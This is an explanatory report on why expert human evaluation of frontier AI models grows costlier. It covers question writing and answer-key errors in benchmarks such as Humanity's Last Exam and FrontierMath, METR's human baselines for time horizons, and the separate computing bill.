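# The rising cost of expert human evaluation as AI systems become more capable

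## What expert evaluation consists of and how its cost is counted

Expert evaluation uses the work of people qualified in a subject to judge what an AI system can do or how well it did on a particular task. AI companies use it to decide whether a new model improves on the last one and whether it is safe to release. Governments and independent research groups use it to check the companies' claims. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A few years ago, a careful layperson could spot many of a language model's mistakes. Models now answer graduate-level science questions and finish programming tasks that take a professional many hours, and fewer people can tell a good answer from one that is only plausible.

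Experts do five main kinds of evaluation work. They write questions and an answer key that decides what counts as correct, usually for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. They provide human baselines, in which a qualified person attempts a task and the AI system is compared with that person's time or success rate. They grade outputs, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for work that has no single correct form. They do red-teaming, in which skilled testers deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. Finally, they work on uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who do not. Experts design these studies, judge the results and sometimes serve as participants.

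One project can draw on several of these. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) recruited 47 people with management experience in Europe to test models on business decisions. They wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, drew up a checklist of five to ten requirements for each question, and graded the answers of six frontier models. For 33 of the questions, they also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers.

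A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. Models can hardly score higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

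*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how saturated a benchmark is. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that length. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), so a gap of half a standard error gives 0.78 and a gap of two gives 0.02. The paper treats 0.7 and above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks examined reached it. That count is less certain than it appears, because the index is also high when the top models are all stuck at the same mediocre score, and because the standard error depends on a modelling choice. The paper replaces the number of questions with its square root. Using the full number instead barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same saturation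 band.

### Three ways to score an output

Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts them by whether a conventional program, an AI judge or a person does the scoring. Nearly all traditional benchmarks use a conventional program, with no language model involved. An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output.

In his own benchmark, MirrorCode, the AI system has to rebuild an existing piece of software without seeing its source code, and a program checks whether the copy behaves like the original. APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from corporate law, consulting and investment banking, uses an AI judge with a rubric detailed enough to check whether the answer deals with a particular contract clause. Human graders score both GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, and the Remote Labor Index, which takes its jobs from a freelancing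 platform.

For most of the field's history, human scoring was hardly practical because, according to Adamczewski, people's time was "way too costly" for benchmarks with a thousand or so samples. At fifteen minutes an answer, scoring a thousand answers takes 250 hours of expert time for a single model, and the next release takes another 250. A program can score a thousand answers at almost no cost, and can score a new model the day it is released.

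Expert grading adds proportionally less to the cost of an evaluation when the test set is tiny. Adamczewski points to demonstrations such as the C compiler that Anthropic had its models write, where the single large output may cost tens of thousands of dollars to produce and a few days of an expert's time adds modestly to that. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, prefers human grading to AI judges because he is unsure whether to believe their qualitative verdicts. He cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the contest's own judges marked anonymous proofs from Google's system as they mark students' work, with two judges for each solution. This was practical largely because the contest had already built its grading system over decades, and few subjects have such a system.

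### A cost identity

The human cost of any of these activities comes down to five quantities:

human cost per month = (number of judgments × hours per judgment × hourly pay × people per judgment) ÷ months the result stays informative

A "judgment" here is one unit of expert work: one question written, one baseline attempted, one answer graded, one red-teaming session, or one participant's session in an uplift study. The formula leaves out recruitment, training and management, so it gives a minimum cost. It divides by the number of months a test stays useful because the same spending provides less use from a test that goes stale in four months than from one that lasts two years.

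The figures below are invented. Suppose an evaluator has experts grade 50 answers and later has to grade 50 answers from much stronger models.

| Factor | Earlier test | Later test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 50 | 50 | ×1 |
| Hours per judgment | 1 | 2 | ×2 |
| Hourly pay | $80 | $120 | ×1.5 |
| People per judgment | 2 | 3 | ×1.5 |
| Total bill | $8,000 | $36,000 | ×4.5 |
| Months informative | 8 | 4 | ÷2 |
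| Cost per month | $1,000 | $9,000 | ×9 |

No single factor more than doubles, and the monthly cost still rises ninefold, because the changes multiply.

*EuroExec* gives figures for most of the terms in the identity. A grader needed about five hours to grade all six models' answers to one question, and two graders read every question. That comes to 413 questions × 5 hours × 2 graders = 4,130 hours, consistent with the total of more than 4,000 that Arnal and colleagues report. Their company, Sovrano AI, paid the experts monthly stipends, and they give no hourly rate. Lee reports that the evaluation group METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the grading would cost about $206,500, not including the cost of writing the questions.

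Capability growth affects the factors unequally, and the evidence is strongest for hours. Grading is quick when models fail badly. Burnham describes a Remote Labor Index job that called for a Superman logo, for which the model produced an unrecognisable blob. He expects finer judgments to be harder. Graders had to read closely in *EuroExec*, where answers averaged about 7,500 words and the best model met 62 percent of the checklist requirements. The effect is starker for human baselines, which take as many hours as the task itself. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate.

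Pay should rise too if harder questions require rarer expertise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the larger group would mostly produce questions too easy to separate frontier systems. This is plausible reasoning about the supply of experts, but it comes with no wage data.

The number of experts needed for each judgment depends on how much they disagree. Arnal and colleagues compared the two graders' preference rankings of the same six answers and found a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With so little agreement, one grader's opinion would have been an unreliable basis for a result. Their study covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether disagreement grows as models improve.

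Speakers on Epoch AI's podcast estimated that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. Burnham estimated that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. It was expensive to make because several experts reviewed each question, and specialists tried questions from outside their own field to confirm that these were hard for outsiders. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found less saturation among expert-curated benchmarks than among others of comparable age, but they don't claim that expert curation is the cause, because age differs so much between the groups. If expert curation does slow saturation, paying experts more at the start keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Graded studies become outdated as new models are released. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that adding newer models to *EuroExec* becomes infeasible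 without repeating the whole study, because the organisation loses access to the experts' time.

The number of judgments is the one factor evaluators can readily cut. Arnal and colleagues resampled the *EuroExec* data and found that 100 questions would typically have been enough to separate each model from the next at the 1 percent significance level. By the same arithmetic, that would have taken 1,000 hours of grading instead of 4,130. But those six models were fairly far apart. If two models score 80 and 76 percent on 1,000 questions, the four-point lead is about 2.2 standard errors, treating the scores as independent. With only 100 questions, the same lead is 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger test sets tend to be less saturated, so cutting questions to save money may also shorten the time for which the test is useful.

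Evaluation can still be worth paying for when its cost per month rises. Adamczewski grants that benchmarks become more expensive as AI systems take on more impressive tasks, but argues that knowing what those systems can do also becomes more valuable. Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, and adds that even a benchmark that turns out to be saturated on the day of release has answered a question. The identity shows only where the money goes, so it can't be used to judge the value of an evaluation.

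### The computing bill

Running the model is a separate expense, and it can be large for AI agents, which work through many steps with software tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the cost of testing OpenAI's flagship model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, one evaluation cost $26,000 and the model scored 62.7 percent. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, the cost fell to $19,000 and the score rose to 99.9 percent.

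Repeating runs increases these costs. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a shared system for testing agents, 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) extrapolates that running the whole evaluation eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

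The two kinds of cost should be counted separately because they can differ widely within one benchmark. In RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, one pass of an AI agent through all seven tasks costs between $140 and $840 in computing, by Hugging Face's estimate. The human baseline took 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or as much as 568 hours. At $50 an hour, which is surely too low for such specialists, 568 hours would cost $28,400. METR can reuse that baseline for every later model, but the computing cost recurs, so computing's share of the total grows over time. AI judges make the two costs harder to separate because they replace hours of human grading with computing charges. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate published research, grading a full set of 20 papers with a cheap AI judge costs $1,320.

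In his 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier warned that if nobody pays for expensive tests of new models, the public may learn of an ability only when it is already cheap to use. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, do better when more is spent on running them. Finding out the most a new model can do is therefore expensive, and Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, so an ability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford to demonstrate today may soon be affordable for almost anyone.

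The forecast of millions is tentative and covers only the cost of running models, so expert labour would be extra. The price range is better supported. Epoch AI tracked the price of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks and found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, including a 40-fold fall for GPT-4's level on graduate science questions. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 33 percent on those questions at $37.50 per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by). By December 2024 a small model, Phi 4, scored 53 percent at $0.12. Epoch AI warns that the steepest falls were recent and may not last. Other estimates show slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

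The cost of expert labour does not fall at even the slower of these rates. Epoch AI's data do not cover agent tasks, but if the cost of those tasks fell at the slow end of its range, matching Astra's $26,000 performance would cost about $2,900 a year later. The grader of the 7,500-word business plan in *EuroExec* would still need just as long to read it.

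## Writing and checking questions that the best models cannot answer

Most questions that specialists draft to defeat the best AI models never reach a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test covering more than a hundred subjects, made by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Their *Nature* article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump a panel of frontier models. About 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, 6,000 of those became candidates, and 2,500 entered the public set. The organisers also kept a private set to check whether models do better on questions their developers could have seen.

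### From draft to answer key

A contributor to HLE had to supply the question, its answer, a worked explanation, and a name and affiliation. The answer had to be short, have only one form that specialists would accept, and could not be something a web search would find. The organisers rejected open-ended questions. These rules make automatic scoring possible, but they exclude many of the questions a specialist might want to ask.

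*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, whose answers can be verified by a program and have less than a 1 percent chance of being guessed. In practice, the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Someone who has helped choose problems for mathematics contests writes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write, and that other problem writers had found the same.

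AI tools speed up some of the drafting. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski, who builds software tasks, guessed that the tools had doubled his speed at building benchmarks, though he stressed that he was unsure. Burnham, who collects unsolved problems for a newer mathematics benchmark, said the models' suggestions had not impressed him and that having the idea is still the bottleneck.

The next step is to test the draft on the models. In HLE's screen, an exact-answer question passed only if several frontier models failed it, and a multiple-choice question passed only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Four in five attempts failed this screen. Some attempts were presumably reworked versions of earlier ones, since the organisers encouraged writers to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

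This step becomes more expensive as models improve. If a model solves a share *s* of the sound drafts, a writer needs on average 1/(1 − *s*) sound drafts to get one that the model does not solve. That is two drafts when the model solves half of them, five at 80 percent and twenty at 95 percent.

GPT-5, a later model, scored 25.3 percent on HLE, so screening with it would have removed about a quarter of the questions that the original panel let through. The change is much larger in mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on Tier 4, FrontierMath's research-level set. Only about five of the 41 private problems there would survive a screen by Fable 5. Replacing all 41 with problems it cannot solve would take roughly 340 drafts at the same mix of difficulty.

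Human review comes next, and its cost rises for a different reason. HLE's reviewers all held a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, which mainly helped the contributor tighten it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to include. A graduate degree was enough to judge whether a question was precise and closed-ended, but perhaps not whether its answer was right, because many questions concern a topic that few people with that degree have studied. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

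FrontierMath problems often fell outside the specialties of even the most distinguished mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of them and said that none were really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. A reviewer can work faster by reading the author's solution, but may then repeat the author's mistake. Solving the problem independently is safer but takes the full time. If that took eight hours on average, checking 350 problems once this way would take 2,800 hours and cost $140,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

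After review, the question writer's answer becomes the key. HLE uses a small language model, o3-mini, to decide whether a response matches the key, for example when one is a decimal and the other a fraction. FrontierMath asks the model being tested for a short Python function that returns the answer, and a script compares the result with the key. With either method, a correct answer scores zero if the key is wrong.

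### From GPQA to FrontierMath

GPQA dates from late 2023, and FrontierMath and HLE grew out of work in 2024, when a text question with a short answer could still separate the best models from human specialists. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Burnham, 2026) calls this design obsolete and GPQA "clearly saturated". It recommends giving up at least one of the features that made the older benchmarks convenient: text-only questions, tasks of a few hours, easy grading, and problems that human experts can solve. Burnham concedes that the replacements take more time and money.

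GPQA, with its reviewers and outside specialists, put most of its effort into proving that questions were hard for people. HLE instead screened questions against models first and sent only those that got through to human reviewers, which let it cover far more subjects. FrontierMath (Besiroglu et al.) used a smaller and more specialised group of writers, working with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, writers of International Mathematical Olympiad questions and Fields medallists. For the later Tier 4, Epoch AI had professors and postdoctoral researchers write problems as short research projects (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

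| | HLE | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2025 | November 2024 | July 2025 |
| Questions | 2,500 public | 300, now 295 | 50, now 43 |
| Writers | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees | More than 60 mathematicians | Professors and postdoctoral researchers |
| Money | $500,000 in prizes | OpenAI funding | OpenAI funding |
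| Early scores | 2.7% (GPT-4o) to 8.5% (DeepSeek R1) | Under 2% | 2% (Grok 4) |
| Later score | About 38%, early 2026 | 87%, June 2026 | 88%, June 2026 |
| Time between | About 13 months | 19 months | 11 months |

HLE's starting scores were low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that the models could answer, and the *Nature* article warns that small movements near zero are poor evidence of progress. Scores after release may be inflated, because developers could by then see the public questions. The figure of about 38 percent comes from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which took it from HLE's public leaderboard.

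*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts the best FrontierMath score in September 2025 at 24.83 percent, by GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 38 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 19 percent on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Part of the rise came from a higher limit on tokens per problem, which Epoch AI increased tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it.

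Forecasts overestimated how long the problems would last. Epoch AI had suggested that AI might leave some Tier 4 problems unsolved for decades. By May 2026, ten months after Tier 4's release, Google's AI co-mathematician, a research assistant made of several cooperating agents, had correctly answered 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves so that the developers never saw them, but the system could use unlimited tokens, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the record for FrontierMath as a whole as 50 percent, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, and reports that the benchmark's makers expected saturation in another year or two. Fable 5's score of 87 percent came within months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a new record on Epoch AI's combined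 index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026.

On these dates, newer and harder sets did not stay useful for longer. GPQA lasted about two years, scores on Tiers 1–3 rose from under 2 percent to 87 percent in 19 months, and Tier 4 scores took 11 months to reach a similar level. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and Tier 4 came out just as models were improving fast at mathematics. HLE covers a broader range of questions, and models were further from a perfect score on it after a year, though errors in its answer key may explain some of the gap.

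### What one question costs

HLE is the only benchmark in this series with published payments. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. That averages $200 per question across the 2,500 public questions. The best models could still improve their scores 13 months after release, so by then the prize money came to at most about $15 per question per month of useful life. If HLE stays useful for as long as GPQA did, the figure will fall to about $8.

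These figures are low because contributors did most of their work without pay. At most 550 questions won money. Winners and the other question writers all received co-authorship of the paper, but the prize pool doesn't include the value of that. Dividing the pool by the 70,000 logged attempts gives about $7 per attempt, or less than nine minutes of work at $50 an hour. The pool also leaves out the cost of reviewers, staff and running several models on every attempt.

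Co-authorship of a famous benchmark loses its appeal to academics with repetition, so a successor would probably have to pay cash for more of the labour. If contributors had been paid for just one hour per attempt, writing alone would have cost $3.5 million, or $1,400 per published question. Over the same 13 months, that is about $108 per question per month, seven times the prize-only figure.

The cost of FrontierMath is known only from outside estimates. One, based on job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, put the total at $400,000 to $2 million, including salaries and overhead. It assumed a thousand problems, nearly three times the number in the finished set. At the advertised rates, writers would have been paid $105,000 to $350,000 for 350 problems. If the useful life of Tiers 1–3 was the 19 months to Fable 5's score, each problem would have cost $16 to $53 a month.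 The true figure could lie well outside that range, since nobody outside the project knows how many writers got which rate.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI, whose own models are tested on the benchmark, has the statements and the solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI withheld for independent testing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admits that it should have told them more systematically. Epoch AI may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission, which limits who can check them for mistakes.

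### Errors in the key

Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of problems, and about one in 20 needed correction, an error rate that looked ordinary at launch. They planned more expert review and larger bounties for finding mistakes.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4. For the first, the grading program had marked correct answers from five configurations of OpenAI's models as wrong. The second problem was misstated, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier, and two solved the corrected version. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points, which could easily change the order of two models with close scores. Epoch AI also found a misstated problem among the ten public examples from the lower tiers. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed but were marked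 wrong under the answer key.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. On 12 June it released version 2, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

According to the changelog, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems had errors, and 338 problems remain. The error rate was 43 percent in Tiers 1–3 and 38 percent in Tier 4, so the harder problems were not more likely to have errors. Their errors do seem to have been harder to repair, since Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with five of 128 in the lower tiers.

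The notices give only a brief outline of how the work was divided. AI tools flagged possible errors, and people reviewed the flags before anything changed. In 2024, human second reviewers had found errors in 5 percent of their sample, while the later audit found an error rate eight times as high. The two figures may use different thresholds, and the 2024 sample came from an earlier version of the set, but these differences probably don't explain most of the gap. It is more likely that the 2024 reviewers missed many errors, since Epoch AI describes the errors as "small but critical" and a tired specialist can easily miss a small error in someone else's long solution.

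Scores rose for all models after the revision, while their ranking stayed much the same. Fable 5's leading score of 88 percent was on the new version, so it reflects both a better model and a better answer key. The AI co-mathematician's result suggests how much the key alone could matter. All seven of the removed Tier 4 problems came from the private set, which shrank from 48 to 41. If the system's 23 correct answers were all on sound problems, its score on version 2 would be at least 56 percent. If it had also been right on all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI corrected, the score would be 85 percent. Both figures are hypothetical, but the score could rise from 48 percent to somewhere in that range without any improvement in the system.

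HLE has also been checked for errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) credits 63 auditors separately from the question writers, and after release the organisers invited the public to report mistakes. Public review was easier for HLE because anyone can read its public questions, whereas FrontierMath has published only 12 problems. But a list of auditors gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether open review left HLE with a more accurate answer key than FrontierMath's.

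There is good reason to expect a high error rate in both. Capable models are marked wrong when a question is hard and also when its answer key is wrong, so screening out the questions they get right tends to keep the mistakes. Suppose five of 100 draft questions have a wrong key, and a model solves 80 percent of the other 95. Screening removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, along with all five bad ones unless the model happens to make the same mistake as the writer. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. If the model solved 95 percent of the sound questions, about half of those left would have wrong keys.

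Human reviewers have to correct this, but they are least reliable on these questions. If a hundred people can check an answer, one of them will probably notice a mistake, but if only three can, and each would need a day, the organisers may get one quick reading. Keeping the questions secret further reduces the number of possible reviewers. Ordinary benchmarks also contain errors, affecting 6.5 percent of questions in MMLU, but any graduate in the subject can find them.

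The same arithmetic applies to the questions that remain unsolved when models score near the top of a benchmark. If a third of FrontierMath's original problems had fatal errors, and a model that scored 50 percent failed all of those, then two-thirds of its failures were due to faulty problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, and argued that less than 70 percent were within reach of models at the time. Faulty problems may explain part of that apparent limit.

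AI tools could help audit FrontierMath only once they were good enough at the mathematics to notice errors, and by then the best model scored close to 90 percent on the corrected set. For most of the benchmark's useful life, its answer key contained errors that nobody had a cheap way to find.

### Whether a short-lived benchmark is worth building

Tier 4 supports Burnham's view that a benchmark has answered a question even if models saturate it immediately. Specialists had thought that some of its 50 problems might remain unsolved for decades, but within a year they learned they were wrong. Writing the problems in advance exposed this serious mistake about the pace of progress.

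Old results can also stay useful when combined. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combines many benchmarks and reports that this method produced new insights from existing data. A test that no longer distinguishes between this year's models can still help show how much they have improved on the earlier models it did distinguish between.

A test that models haven't saturated can still be uninformative, though. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* looks at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems won gold medals by solving five of six problems. The five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Models of widely different ability would have got the same score on such a test. FrontierMath distinguished between models better because its tiers run from undergraduate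 problems to research, and models moved through the whole range.

The error audit weakens Burnham's argument in one respect and strengthens it in another. Comparisons between models mostly survived the revision, so anyone who used FrontierMath to ask which model was better got roughly the right answer. Anyone who read 50 percent as the share of such mathematics that a model could do was misled, perhaps badly. But errors in the answer key mainly lower scores. A wrong key can turn a correct answer into a failure, but it very rarely turns a failure into a success when a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of matching the key. Only high scores on FrontierMath were therefore trustworthy before the audit. Showing that a model can't do something requires a more accurate key than showing that it can.

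The most practical way to spend less is to find out early whether models will soon solve a question set. Burnham recommends writing a small batch of problems near the set's maximum difficulty, trying them on current models, and dropping the project if the models solve them. At HLE's prize-only rate, ten questions cost $2,000. Even at several times that price, the test costs far less than six months of work on a set that models can already solve when it is released. If the models fail the batch, someone with the expertise to solve the ten problems still has to do so independently before the project commissions the next three hundred.

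## Human baselines for tasks that take days or weeks

METR rates each of its test tasks by how long people need to complete it, so it pays professionals to do the tasks from start to finish. Rating tasks by time puts a two-second question and an eight-hour programming job on the same scale, which lets METR compare GPT-2 with current models. It also makes testing more expensive as models improve, because measuring a model that can do a month's work means timing people on tasks that take a month.

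### From recorded attempts to a time horizon

METR's main figure for a model is its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Of these, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and they take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are RE-Bench's eight-hour research-engineering tasks. METR added the other 66 to test very weak models. They are single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

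For HCAST, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR rates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight is rated at four hours, whereas the ordinary average would be five. RE-Bench participants instead have eight hours to get the best score they can, and their average score becomes the pass mark for models.

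Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so the probability of success is 50 percent.

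Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. A factor of five corresponds to a slope β of about 0.86, using natural logarithms. A model with that slope and a two-hour horizon at 50 percent success would succeed on 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and about 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

A model's success rate on an individual task can be far from the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

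### The labour behind the ratings

The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. RE-Bench's 71 attempts took at most 568 of those hours and the single-step tasks took very few, so the HCAST attempts took roughly 2,000. Those attempts covered only some of HCAST's tasks, which total 189 according to *Think Fast* (2026).

At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $100,000. That fits an estimate by METR's David Rein, who told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Rein thought that creating the tasks was still more expensive and difficult than timing people on them.

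Many human attempts did not produce a usable completion time. The paper's appendix reports 286 successes in about 460 HCAST attempts (62 percent), while its main text reports the same 286 successes in 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined (51 percent). On longer tasks, the success rate was often below half.

METR leaves failures out of its ratings, partly because people often failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because the bonus scheme made it more profitable to move on to an easier task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human participants the same way as for models, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid participants to spend up to eight hours on a task. But some failures reflect the difficulty of the task, and leaving those out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

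By contrast, unfamiliarity with the code lengthens baseline times. When METR gave contractors several real problems from one of its own code repositories, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An eight-hour rating is therefore best read as the time a competent newcomer takes when they succeed. A company's own engineer might finish the same task in a few hours.

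### Few measured times for the longest tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number rated at eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26. In the earlier suite, it had measured human times for six of the 14.

Estimates of strong models' time horizons are uncertain because there are too few long tasks. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, the first four from METR's January release and the last from Lee.

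| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The interval is so wide because of the mix of tasks, not the correction. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98 percent of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, but those results give almost no information about whether its horizon is nearer 10 hours or 50. Only tasks that the model sometimes fails can narrow the estimate, and the suite had few of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the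 estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20.

Even these intervals don't account for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a human. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs, while keeping each task's human time fixed. If an expert estimates 20 hours for a task that would really take 10, the interval doesn't reflect the mistake.

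METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the 131 days that METR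 calculated in January for models since 2023.

### What month-long baselines would cost

Testing a model with a 40-hour horizon requires tasks that take people well over 40 hours. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take 160 hours (four weeks of full-time work), with three successful attempts at each. One attempt would cost $8,000 at the minimum rate.

Three successful completions per task would be a modest standard. METR reports that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise its ratings by about 25 percent. Completion times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so that gap implies that a single person's time is typically off by a factor of about two. Averaging three people's times reduces this to a factor of about 1.5.

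Three successes on each of 30 month-long tasks makes 90 successes. At the 62 percent success rate, that takes about 145 attempts, or 23,200 hours, which is about nine times the human labour behind the 2025 paper. At $50 an hour, it costs $1.16 million. The calculation assumes that people fail month-long tasks no more often than shorter ones, that failed attempts run to full length, and that $50 an hour is enough to attract people for a month. It excludes bonuses, recruitment and the cost of creating the tasks.

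The success rate is the weakest assumption. The cost would be $1.4 million at a success rate of 51 percent and $2.4 million at 30 percent. If people who failed stopped halfway through on average, the original estimate would fall to $940,000.

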